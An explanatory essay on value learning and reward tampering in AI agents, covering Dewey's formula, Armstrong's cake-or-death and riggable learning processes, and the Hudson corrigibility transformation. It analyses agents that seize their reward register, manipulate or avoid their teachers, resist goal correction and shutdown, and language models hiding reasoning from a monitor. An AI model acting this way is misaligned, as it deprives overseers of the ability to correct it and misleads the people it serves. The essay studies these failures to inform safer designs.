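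*What is ambitious value learning?*, a post on the idea of learning a full utility function from human behavior, gives two reasons to doubt that anyone could specify such a function by thinking hard. Even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, and the field has a long record of systems that exploited such errors. Hibbard illustrates the danger with the head of the corporation, who gives up trying to understand the server's model and tells it to maximize profits. A human manager would balance this instruction against norms such as not killing and not stealing. The server would treat those norms as legal risks and break them wherever it could avoid the legal consequences. Hibbard thinks no set of rules can adequately describe human values, so he wants the system to learn them statistically.

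The stability of a realistic agent makes errors in $U$ worse. Suppose the car's designers forgot about cyclists and want to correct this after a month. The car evaluates the correction by its present $U$, which counts only delays. A corrected car would slow down for cyclists and arrive later, so the correction scores badly. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems of realistic agents, which will resist attempts to change a wrongly specified first utility function. A reward maximizer would at least have responded to the examiner's dial until it could control the dial itself.

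There is also a technical obstacle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams (2019)* notes that an agent can most easily judge its plans by its present reward function when it knows what that function is. Dewey's second step is for designers who cannot tell the agent what the function is.

### Dewey's value-learning formula

A value learner starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for judging between them. Dewey's formula for its choice of action is

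$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid\text{history},\,a_k)\;\sum_{U}U(h)\;P_2(U\mid h)$$

It has three factors:

- $P_1(h\mid\text{history},a_k)$ is the probability that the complete history will be $h$ if the agent now takes action $a_k$. It does the work that $P$ did before.
- $U(h)$ is the score that one candidate gives to that history. The inner sum runs over every candidate in the pool.
- $P_2(U\mid h)$ is the evidence rule. It gives the probability that $U$ is the right utility function if $h$ is what happens.

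The inner sum is the average score of a history, with each candidate weighted by its probability given that history. The outer sum averages these scores over all possible histories. If the pool contains a single function, its probability is always 1 and the formula reduces to the one for an observation-utility maximizer.

Experience can test $P_1$ but not $P_2$, because $P_2$ determines what observations mean for the goal. The designers therefore have to specify that a guest's "tea, please" is evidence for a utility function that favors tea. How they could find the right pool and the right rule is a separate, large question.

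The evidence rule also applies to the complete history $h$, including the part that hasn't happened yet. The agent judges each possible future by what it would believe about the goal if that future happened.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose a robot has to bring a guest a drink. Its pool contains a tea function, which gives 1 if the guest gets tea and 0 otherwise, and a coffee function, which does the same for coffee. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to the tea function being right and 0.4 to the coffee function. It can also ask the guest, which lowers utility by 0.1 under either function and reveals which one is right.

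If the robot serves tea without asking, it learns nothing about the goal, and the score is $0.6\times1+0.4\times0=0.6$. Serving coffee without asking scores 0.4. Asking can lead to two histories. With probability 0.6 the guest says "tea", the evidence rule gives the tea function probability 1, and the robot serves tea for a score of $1-0.1=0.9$. With probability 0.4 the guest says "coffee", and the robot serves coffee for the same score. Asking therefore scores 0.9, so the robot asks.

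It would ask if asking reduced utility by less than 0.4, the probability that tea served unasked would be the wrong drink. If it were 95 percent sure of tea, it would serve tea without asking, because doing so would have an expected utility of 0.95.

The robot asks only because the formula uses the beliefs it will have after the answer. If it scored every future by its present beliefs, it would count tea as worth 0.6 and coffee as worth 0.4 even after hearing "coffee". It would then serve tea whatever the guest said, and asking would yield $0.6-0.1=0.5$, less than not asking. A value learner has a reason to find out what its goal is because $P_2$ depends on the whole of $h$.

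A reward maximizer can behave just as sensibly. Suppose the guest gives it a reward of 1 for the right drink, and asking reduces the reward by 0.1. Its options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, so it asks too. Now suppose both robots can also set their own reward to 1 with no penalty. The reward maximizer does so, because 1 is better than 0.9, and the guest gets no drink. For the value learner, the tea and coffee functions both assign 0 to a history in which a register reads 1 and no drink arrives, so that history scores 0 regardless of how the evidence rule uses the register to weight the two functions.

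The example supports the main part of Dewey's proposal. The value learner wasn't told at the start which drink was right, but it found out, acted on what it learned and had no use for a faked reward. Dewey also claimed that such an agent could not push its own beliefs about the goal in a convenient direction. The example doesn't test that claim because it assumes the guest's answer is reliable.

### Why the learner keeps learning

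A simpler design for a robot that learns its goal fails because it gives the robot a reason to avoid learning. In this design, the robot has whichever utility function is currently the most probable, and that function is replaced when the evidence changes. The robot starts with the tea function, by which serving tea at once is worth 1. Asking is worth only 0.5, because in 40 percent of cases the guest will say "coffee", the robot will switch functions and no tea will arrive. The robot therefore does better by its current function if it avoids the question or disables the part of its program that makes the switch. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

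Dewey's value learner never switches functions. Its inner sum can be written as a single function of the history:

$$V(h)=\sum_U U(h)\,P_2(U\mid h)$$

In the example, $V$ is 0.9 if the robot asks and serves the drink the guest names, and $-0.1$ if it asks and serves the other one. It is 0.6 for serving tea without asking, 0.4 for serving coffee without asking, and 0 for serving no drink. The guest's answer rules out some of the histories but does not change these values. A value learner is thus an observation-utility maximizer whose fixed utility function is $V$, and if it is realistic, it will protect $V$ as it would any other utility function. Since the evidence rule is part of $V$, protecting $V$ means continuing to learn.

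The robot will also protect a bad evidence rule. Suppose the designers carelessly count every sentence containing "tea" as proof of the tea function. A guest says "anything but tea", and the robot brings tea. If the designers later try to correct the rule, the robot will judge the correction by the old $V$, according to which the corrected robot would bring such guests the wrong drink. So although the designers no longer have to state the goal correctly at the first attempt, they still have to state correctly what counts as evidence for it.

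### The scales of rival utility functions

So far, the tea and coffee functions have both given 1 for the right drink. Suppose the coffee function gives 10 instead, while the penalty for asking is still 0.1.

| Option | Right drink worth 1 under both functions | Right coffee worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve tea | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Serve coffee | 0.4 | 4 |
| Ask, then serve | 0.9 | 4.5 |

Asking is still the best option, but if the guest is on the phone and the robot can't ask, it will now bring coffee, even though it still thinks tea is more likely to be right. It will keep bringing coffee until it is more than $\frac{10}{11}$, or about 91 percent, sure of tea. The new scale can also change what the robot does when it is free to ask. A robot that was 95 percent sure of tea used to serve it without asking. Asking is now worth $0.95+0.5-0.1=1.35$, so the robot interrupts the guest.

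The formula multiplies each candidate's score by that candidate's probability, so a larger scale can have the same effect as a higher probability. When the robot can't ask, giving the coffee function ten times the scale is equivalent to keeping the scales equal and raising its probability from 40 to 87 percent.

The robot can't learn the right scale along with the right drink, because a person's preferences fix a utility function only up to the choice of zero point and unit, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If the designers multiply the entire coffee function by 10, including the penalty for asking, it ranks all lotteries exactly as it did before. (Asking is then worth 4.14 to the robot instead of 4.5, and it is still the best option.) A guest described by the original function would give the same answers and make the same choices as a guest described by the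 multiplied one. Every observation of the guest is therefore equally likely under both functions, so if the designers put both in the pool, updating by Bayes's rule would leave their relative probability unchanged.

Fixing the scale requires deciding how bad it is to bring a coffee drinker tea, compared with bringing a tea drinker coffee. The guest is one or the other, so none of the guest's actual preferences compares the two. Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when weighing rival ethical theories, and call it the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. It also arises in *A fungibility theorem*, an online essay about agents with several values. The essay shows that a rational agent of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind must act as if it maximized a weighted sum of its values, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

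The choice of zero point is less troublesome. If the designers add 5 to every score of the coffee function, each of the robot's options gains $0.4\times5=2$, and the ranking stays the same. The ranking could change if some of the robot's options raised the expected probability of the coffee function, because those options would gain more than 2.

An obvious way to fix the scales is to normalize them, so that each candidate gives 1 to its best history and 0 to its worst. Hibbard's chapter on learning human values has a section on normalizing utility values. Normalizing would restore the original numbers in the drinks example, but the result depends on which histories are possible. Suppose that the coffee function, with its original values of 1 and 0, also gives $-9$ to a history in which the robot scalds the guest, which the robot would never do. Normalizing then maps the range from $-9$ to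 1 onto the range from 0 to 1, so under the coffee function the right drink is still worth 1 but the wrong drink is worth 0.9. A robot that is 80 percent sure of the coffee function will switch to tea, which scores $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.9=0.92$, against 0.8 for coffee.

Just limiting the scores doesn't help much either. The self-modification paper, for example, requires utilities to be between 0 and 1 at each step. That keeps any candidate from dominating all the others, but one function could still use the full range while another stayed below 0.1.

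Reinforcement learning doesn't leave designers with this problem in the same form. The driving examiner has one dial, and turning it to 1 gives the car the same reward whether the examiner is pleased about a smooth stop or a wide berth for a cyclist. The examiner therefore puts every judgment on one scale while making it. Dewey's formula adds up scores from different candidates as if they were already on a common scale, and no amount of evidence from the guest can set that scale. Designers using value learning therefore have to choose in advance how to compare the scores, which reinforcement learning leaves to the examiner.

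### Whether any agent fits the description

A more general objection is that calling an agent a utility maximizer explains nothing, because every agent can be described that way. For example, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to a history if every action in it is the one a thermostat would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The thermostat maximizes this function. Dewey used this construction in a draft of his paper to show that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer, and Everitt and colleagues give a version of it for any policy.

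The objection is right about observation-utility maximizers as a class. A reinforcement learner is also one, since its utility function is the sum of the rewards in its history, and it will take over its reward channel whenever doing so would increase that sum. Calling an agent an observation-utility maximizer therefore gives no assurance about how it will behave. The car ignored its dial because its designers had chosen a $U$ that did not depend on the dial.

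The construction does not work in reverse. Giving the agent a reward equal to $U(h)$ at the end would seem to turn every observation-utility maximizer into a reward maximizer, with all the faults that Dewey found in reward maximizers, but this uses "reward" in a different sense. In AIXI, a reward is an input from the environment, whereas $U(h)$ is a number that the agent calculates for a future it is only considering. Engineers could build either agent with the same hardware, a box that computes $U$. If the agent uses the box to evaluate its plans, it will also use it to evaluate a plan to tamper with the box, and that plan will score badly. An agent that instead learns to predict the box's output and tries to make that number large will favor tampering, since tampering can raise the output.

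The proposal is therefore still meaningful as a way to design agents. The thermostat's utility function is useless for that purpose, because nobody can compute it without already knowing what the thermostat would do. A utility function helps a designer when it is easier to write than the behavior it leads to. In chess, for example, checkmate is much easier to define than good play. With such a function and the agent's predictions, a designer can also work out what the agent would do with an option it has never had before, such as free access to its own reward register.

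The same test applies to value learning. Since $V$ is itself a fixed utility function, the pool and the evidence rule don't make any new behavior possible. They let designers specify $V$ in pieces, which is worthwhile only if the pieces are easier to write than the whole. In the drinks example they are hardly easier, because $V$ is close to "bring what the guest asks for", which a programmer could write directly. Value learning is more promising for driving. Nobody can write down the value of every possible drive, but a designer might be able to specify how an examiner's verdict on one drive bears on a set of candidate functions. The agent could then calculate what that implies for drives the examiner never saw.

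## When the agent can steer what it learns

The example of the robot that learned which drink to bring by asking the guest assumed a reliable answer. In practice, people's answers often depend on how the question is worded. Suppose that the trouble of making coffee lowers utility by 0.3 under both the tea and coffee functions. If the robot asks "What would you like?", 60 percent of guests say "tea". If it asks "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?", 90 percent do, because most coffee drinkers are too polite to object. Under the evidence rule, whatever drink the guest names is the right one.

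Asking still lowers the score by 0.1, so the robot scores 0.9 when it serves tea and 0.6 when it serves coffee. Its expected score is $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.6=0.78$ with the neutral question and $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.6=0.87$ with the leading question. The robot therefore asks the leading question, and three out of four coffee drinkers get tea.

Dewey believed that a value learner would have no reason to do this. According to a footnote in *Learning What to Value*, if $P$ obeys the axioms of probability, the agent cannot purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function. The robot with the leading question seems to be a counterexample.

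### What Dewey's footnote requires

The footnote is correct if the agent's predictions and its evidence rule come from one joint distribution over goals and histories, and if the right goal does not depend on what the agent does. Let $\pi$ be a policy that the agent is considering. Given a joint distribution, the average of the agent's later beliefs about a utility function $U$ is

$$\sum_h P_1(h\mid\text{history},\pi)\,P_2(U\mid h)=P(U\mid\text{history},\pi)$$

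If the right goal does not depend on the agent's actions, the right-hand side equals the agent's present belief, $P(U\mid\text{history})$, for every policy $\pi$, so no policy can shift the average. One answer can still change the belief a great deal, as when "coffee" raises the probability of the coffee function from 0.4 to 1, but the other possible answers must lower that probability enough to keep the average at 0.4.

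The robot's evidence rule does not fit its predictions in this way. A robot with a joint distribution would account for the fact that guests who want tea always say so, and that three quarters of those who want coffee also say "tea" when asked the leading question. After hearing "tea", it would assign the tea function a probability of $\frac{0.6}{0.9}=\frac23$, and after hearing "coffee", 0. The average of these probabilities is $0.9\times\frac23=0.6$, which equals the initial probability. For this robot, the leading question is worth only 0.57, less than the 0.6 it gets by serving tea without asking. The neutral question is still worth 0.78, so the robot asks that one.

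However, the careless rule breaks no axiom of probability. After every possible answer, it gives the two functions probabilities that add up to 1, and the robot's predictions also obey the axioms. Dewey's formula takes $P_1$ and $P_2$ as separate inputs and does not require them to be consistent with each other.

A joint distribution is not enough either if the robot can change what the guest wants. Suppose it can truthfully remark that the coffee has been standing since morning, and 90 percent of guests who hear this really do want tea. The robot's beliefs are accurate, but the probability that tea is right still depends on whether it makes the remark. Making the remark and serving tea is worth 0.9, so the robot prefers that to asking an honest question. Probability theory does not determine whether this is manipulation or helpful advice.

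An online reply to Dewey, *Value learners and wireheading*, concludes that the footnote's guarantee is useful for safety only if designers understand and trust the overall utility function the agent ends up maximizing, the $V$ of the previous section. As a test, the essay suggests asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrites people's brains would raise the agent's expected utility. Even a program that only flags handwritten nines can fail this test. If it learns from people's corrections and scores its actions by the utility function it expects to have later, it could gain by turning those people into easier teachers.

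An agent would rarely need anything so drastic. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists subtler methods. A program that learns by asking questions could choose whom to ask, or wait to ask until they were tired. It could use words that its respondents understood differently. If it was supposed to generalize from simple cases, it could pick the cases that produced the generalization it wanted. For example, people tend to judge diverting a train onto one person differently from pushing someone in front of the train, although the two are formally similar.

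### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the views that it is right to bake people a cake and that it is right to kill them. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. The cake utility function gives one point per cake, and the death utility function gives one point per death. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer which is right, and it will take the answer as final.

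In the naive version, the agent scores its future actions using its current beliefs. If it asks, it has a 50% chance of hearing "cake" and baking one cake, which it now values at $0.5\times1$, and a 50% chance of hearing "death" and causing three deaths, which it now values at $0.5\times3$. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, which scores 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

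This error would have stopped the drinks robot from asking. Dewey's formula gives asking a value of $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$, so the agent asks. Armstrong calls the naive error obvious in a toy model but easy to make without noticing.

The sophisticated version uses the right formula and still goes wrong. Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will become certain of the cake function and bake one cake, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, its beliefs remain evenly split, because its evidence rule changes them only when it hears an answer. Killing three people then has an expected score of $0.5\times3=1.5$, so the agent avoids the question and kills them, although it knows the programmer would have said "cake".

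With different payoffs, the same agent would want to ask. If it could make three cakes or cause only one death, and still foresaw the answer "cake", asking would be worth 3 points and not asking 1.5. It would then sacrifice up to 1.5 points for the answer, and Armstrong points out that this sacrifice could include serious harm to people.

This agent lacks a joint distribution. It is sure that it would hear "cake", and sure that "cake" would settle the matter, yet it does not believe that cake is right. Bayes's rule rules out this combination for ordinary facts. If $O$ is an observation the agent is about to make and $F$ is some fact, then

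$$P(F\mid O)P(O)+P(F\mid \text{not }O)P(\text{not }O)=P(F)$$

The average of the agent's later beliefs equals its present belief. An agent that knows what it will believe tomorrow should therefore believe it today, a rule close to what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the reflection principle. Armstrong asks for the same thing in beliefs about goals. If $C(U)$ means that $U$ is the correct utility function, then for every $U$ and every action $a$,

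$$E\big(P(C(U)\mid a)\big)=P(C(U))$$

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics", and it still lets the agent learn. If the agent expects the answers "cake" and "death" with equal probability, asking can move its probability for the cake function from 0.5 to 0 or 1, because the average remains 0.5. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already be certain of the cake function, so it bakes one cake whether or not it asks and gains nothing by avoiding the question.

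### Statements that mix facts and values

This condition has a gap. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of another, and before it has to act it will find out which one it can make three of. If it never learns anything about what is right, it will make three of that thing, for an expected score of $0.5\times3=1.5$.

Now a reliable source is about to tell the agent that the right thing to make is the hard one. After hearing this, the agent would make one of whichever thing turns out to be hard and score 1, so it avoids hearing the statement. If the source were about to say that the right thing is the easy one, the agent would expect to score 3 and would go to some trouble to listen.

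Conservation of expected ethics does not rule out either reaction. Cake and death are symmetric in the story, so the expected probability of the cake function is 0.5 whatever the agent does. But the statement changes the link between facts and values. Given that death is easy, an agent that hears "the right thing is the hard one" will assign the death function a probability of 0, while an agent that blocked its ears would leave it at 0.5.

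Armstrong repairs the condition by requiring it to hold given any fact $F$ as well:

$$E\big(P(C(U)\mid F,a)\big)=P(C(U)\mid F)$$

The agent in the example must then believe beforehand that whichever of cake and death is easy to make is the wrong one. It will make the hard one anyway, so it has no reason to avoid the statement. It now wants information about its goal for the ordinary reason that the information helps it make better decisions.

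The repaired condition describes a good value learner without explaining how to build one. Armstrong suggests starting from rough initial probabilities and adjusting them until the equalities hold, but doubts that this would work in general. The condition may also be too strong to be useful because it covers every fact about the world, so designers may have to restrict it to certain facts. Everitt and Hutter later used a related consistency constraint for agents that learn their goal from reward.

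### An agent that doesn't mind changing its goal

Armstrong also tried a different design that drops probabilities over utility functions. At any time the agent has one utility function, and people can send a signal that replaces it. An ordinary agent would seek or resist the signal depending on whether the change would serve its current goal. Armstrong's agent receives a correction that exactly cancels the motive to do either.

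Suppose the agent now maximizes $u$ and the signal tells it to maximize $v$. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Write $u\to v$ for a signal that gets through and $u\to u$ for one that doesn't. After the change the agent maximizes

$$v-E(v\mid u\to v)+E(u\mid u\to u)$$

together with any constants left over from earlier changes. For example, let the agent expect 10 points from $u$ if nothing changes, and 4 points from $v$ after a change. Its new score is $v-4+10$, and the expected value of that is still 10. If it secretly prepared the world so that $v$ would yield 7 points, the formula would subtract 7 and it would still expect 10. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on $u$ before the change and purely on $v$ afterward, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof requires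 that the agent can produce only a limited amount of utility.

An agent this indifferent to its future makes strange decisions. If it can have 5 points of $u$ today or 6 next week, it waits, even when it knows it will have switched to $v$ by then, so it gets neither. It will ruin anything it is about to value in exchange for a very small gain in $u$. Armstrong concedes that this "may still be an undesirable behaviour". The agent also has no motive to preserve the equipment that delivers the signal, and it could build helpers that ignore the signal.

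It also loses much of value learning's appeal. The drinks robot accepted a penalty of 0.1 to ask the guest because it expected the answer to improve its score. An indifferent agent gains nothing from a change of goal, so it would not accept any penalty to bring one about. Armstrong notes that designers could add a preference for learning. The agent would then no longer be indifferent, but they could calculate by how much.

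### Asking a parent

Five years later, Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg treated these problems more generally in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which studies agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. Their "reward functions" score complete histories, so they are utility functions in Dewey's sense. Their "learning process" is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history, which makes it the same as Dewey's evidence rule. The definition is deliberately broad. The short technical note *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* points out that any method that learns a reward function, whether from questions or from watching people, ends up with such probabilities.

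The running example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles the question. The banker function gives 10 points and the doctor function gives 1, because it is easier to succeed as a banker. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what it believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
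|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker" and father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot change its expected result, at any point in the history, by choosing a different policy. Formally, the average reward function

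$$\sum_h P(h\mid\text{history},\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise the process is riggable. The child who knows that its parents disagree can get either career by choosing whom to ask, so it is picking its goal under the name of learning it.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on which environment $\mu$ the agent is in, and the agent's beliefs about the reward function follow from its beliefs about the environment:

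$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

This equation includes both requirements behind Dewey's footnote. The agent derives $P(\mu\mid h)$ from its own predictions by Bayes's rule, and $P(R\mid\mu)$ does not depend on the agent's actions. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, so Dewey's claim is true of all of them.

The child with four equally likely worlds shows that the converse can fail. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking if it asks the mother and certain of medicine if it asks the father. If some fact about each world determined the right career, both careers would have to be the right one in this world, which is a contradiction. When the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, and the process is unriggable only because the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely.

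In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a drug with no effect on average, and an uninfluenceable one is like a drug with no effect on any patient. A drug that cures half the patients and harms the other half may have no effect on average, even though it affects every patient.

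Intuition can be a poor guide to which processes are safe. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 paper, uses the riddle of two guards, one of whom always lies. An agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It could ask a guard at random and believe the answer, or it could investigate which guard is honest and believe that guard once it is sure. The second method sounds better but is riggable. If the agent is nearly sure that the red guard is honest and will say "cake", and death is easier to produce, it can stop investigating just short of certainty. A more powerful agent could force the guard to say "death" first and become certain afterward. Asking a guard at random is a proper learning process because the answer depends on facts the agent doesn't control, even though it leads to the wrong goal half the time.

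### A chess player that chooses to lose

An unriggable process can still let the agent reverse its goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play a game of chess in which a coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white, and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black, and its reward function gives 1 if white doesn't win. Before the coin lands, the agent may press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

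The probability that the agent ends up with the reward function for white is one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still presses the switch, because it then earns its reward when its own side loses, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

The switch changes which goal goes with which side of the coin but leaves the overall probability of each goal unchanged. Armstrong's first condition therefore does not exclude it, which is the same gap that mixed statements had exposed. The repaired condition would exclude it, because given heads, the probability of the reward function for white is 1 without the switch and 0 with it.

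Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The agent's choices depend only on that expected function, so it behaves identically under both. But to make the four-world parent example uninfluenceable, they have to say that when both parents would answer "banker", the right goal is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which nobody would have suggested to the child. The chess player also has an uninfluenceable counterpart that throws its games. The theorem concerns which behaviors are possible and does not establish whether people would recognize the underlying facts as deciding the goal.

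A process that is unriggable only by coincidence can become riggable when the agent learns something new. In another post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, the undecided child is now a robot and finds one parent's diary. If the mother's diary raises the chance that she will answer "banker" from 50 to 80 percent, while the father's chance stays at 50, the robot can steer toward banking by asking the mother, so the process has become riggable. In a contrasting example from the post, a ghost with its own opinion about the robot's career takes over whichever parent the robot asks. Finding the ghost's diary would change the expected answer from both parents by the same amount, so the robot would gain nothing by choosing between them.

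### Giving up reward under every goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is a mistake under every one of its candidate goals. Suppose the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" also faces a penalty of 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. Asking the father is then better under both utility functions. It is worth 10 rather than 9 under the banker function, and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function.

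The child asks the mother because it will then end up with the banker function and score 9, while asking the father would leave it with the doctor function and a score of 1. It accepts a needless penalty to get a goal that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The chess player earns its reward by losing games, but no other policy is certain to score higher under both of its reward functions. They also prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be reassigned so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. In the parent example, this means keeping the questions and answers but changing what "banker" and "doctor" stand for. A designer might test a riggable process with one pair of goals and see nothing wrong, then find that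 it misbehaves with another pair.

The result also distinguishes rigging from an honest disagreement about which goal is correct, because an observer with no opinion about banking and medicine can still say that the child made a mistake.

### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the parent example on a 4-by-3 grid. At the start, the money is one square north of the agent, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money is worth 10 points under the banker function, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 point under the doctor function. Both functions subtract 0.1 points for every turn. The first parent the agent visits determines which function is right, and until then each has a probability of one half.

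The agents learned by Q-learning, a common method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation. Armstrong and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each set-up. They compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, for which the right function is always the one the mother would name if asked. They also used the mother's answer to measure the standard agent's actual performance.

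| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Visits father, then obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
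| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Visits father, then obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent spends five turns going to the mother and back to hear an answer it already knows, because its evidence rule gives the banker function a probability of 1 only if her answer is in the history. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. This is better by both reward functions, so the standard agent is again sacrificing reward with certainty.

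The second case is Cake or Death on a grid. The agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, which earns only 1 point. By not asking, it keeps the probability of the banker function at one half and values the money at $0.5\times10-0.1=4.9$. It has earned nothing and wasted a turn according to the doctor function, which both parents would have endorsed.

The agent in the third case visits the father because he is closer. It scores 5.2 when the parents agree and −0.3 when they disagree, because it then goes after the wrong object, so its average is 2.45. This figure depends on counting the mother as the authority. If the father were the authority, the same agent would have a true score of 5.2. The experiment confirms the theory in a world simple enough to calculate by hand, but it can't show how often larger systems would discover such tricks. The refusal to ask is the more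 revealing failure because it would be a failure whichever parent were the authority.

### What would have been in the envelope

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general remedy. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions that one might give to a new agent:

- If the agent is to maximize the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable. It can only find out what the envelope contains.
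- If it is to maximize whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself.
- If it is to maximize what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent could still write a message, but its own message would tell it nothing about the one that somebody else would have written.

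The same can be done for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$, such as "go and ask the mother". In each environment $\mu$, the right reward function is the one that the agent would have learned by following that policy:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

The agent can depart from the default policy and use everything it observes as evidence about what that policy would have revealed. With this remedy, the drinks robot could pursue whatever the guest would have asked for in reply to a neutral question. Asking a leading question would be a poor way to learn that answer, and the remark about the stale coffee would not change it.

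For this remedy to work, the agent must be good at estimating what would have happened had events gone differently. Designers also have to choose the default policy and define its terms. As Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, a process of asking a parent requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", and a flaw in either would become part of the goal.

*Value learners and wireheading* proposes a less demanding method. To predict how its values will be updated, the agent uses a model that leaves out its own influence on the updates, so it sees no gain in manipulating its teachers. This model "doesn't have to be right, it just has to exist". But the agent must use one model to plan its actions and another to predict what it will learn, which the essay calls a weird sort of doublethink.

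Koen Holtman, who works on related designs, objects to the whole approach in a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*. A learning process could assign probability 1, after every history, to a reward function that measures how much the agent's teacher smiles. This process is uninfluenceable because nothing the agent does can change the goal, but the agent would still have an incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman thinks this line of mathematics is "most likely a dead end" unless researchers add constraints that treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment.

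The example is sound, but it shows a limit to the property's scope more than a fault in it. An uninfluenceable process removes the agent's motive to change which goal it will learn, but does not protect against a bad goal that the agent has already learned or that the designers put in the pool.

A more damaging limitation arises when people can correct a learning process by modifying it while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues write that such a process "will almost certainly be riggable". If a modification changes the goal, anything the agent does to affect the modification also affects the goal. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to write its own. To prevent this with an uninfluenceable process, designers must work out a great deal rigorously in advance.

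Much of the convenience that Dewey hoped to recover is therefore at risk. The driving examiner could respond on the spot to something nobody had foreseen, and could reconsider a week later. A counterfactual learner could still learn a great deal from the examiner's verdicts, but it would treat them only as evidence of what the default policy would have revealed. If the designers realized after a month that they had chosen the wrong examiner or the wrong questions, telling the agent would not change its goal unless they had allowed for such news in the evidence rule. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to specify and modify.

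### Accepting corrections without seeking them

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) returns to the idea of indifference. It starts with an agent that has some goal and lets the agent accept or refuse updates to that goal with every action. Since the agent can refuse without penalty, it no longer has any reason to go out of its way to prevent updates. Hudson then replaces the goal with a new one. Under the new goal, the reward for an action is the total reward the agent predicts under the old goal if it takes that action and refuses updates, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts them. The agent considers only this immediate reward when it chooses.

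Hudson gives the example of an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose that going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent would refuse to shut down and 5 on average if it would obey, while the detour is worth 8 either way. The original agent goes straight and refuses. If designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour. Under the new goal, going straight is worth 10 with refusal and 10 plus the bonus with acceptance. The detour is worth 2 less in each case, so the agent goes straight and accepts any request it receives.

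Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal performs as well as one with the old goal until an update request arrives. The transformation worked in gridworld experiments, and a version of it in the prompt sharply reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down by a monitor. Hudson criticizes several earlier designs, including one by Holtman, for failing when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself.

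If the agent can block updates without giving anything up, the new goal doesn't discourage it from doing so, so Hudson advises designing the update channel so that the agent must give up at least a little to disrupt it. Like Armstrong's indifferent agent, the transformed agent has no special reason to look for corrections. Its old goal could be that of a value learner, which rewards asking questions, but the people who send the updates would still have to notice any mistakes in the evidence rule themselves.

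### People whose preferences change

In an uninfluenceable process, some fact that the agent cannot alter must determine the goal. If the agent is supposed to serve what a person wants but can change what that person wants, it is unclear which fact that should be.

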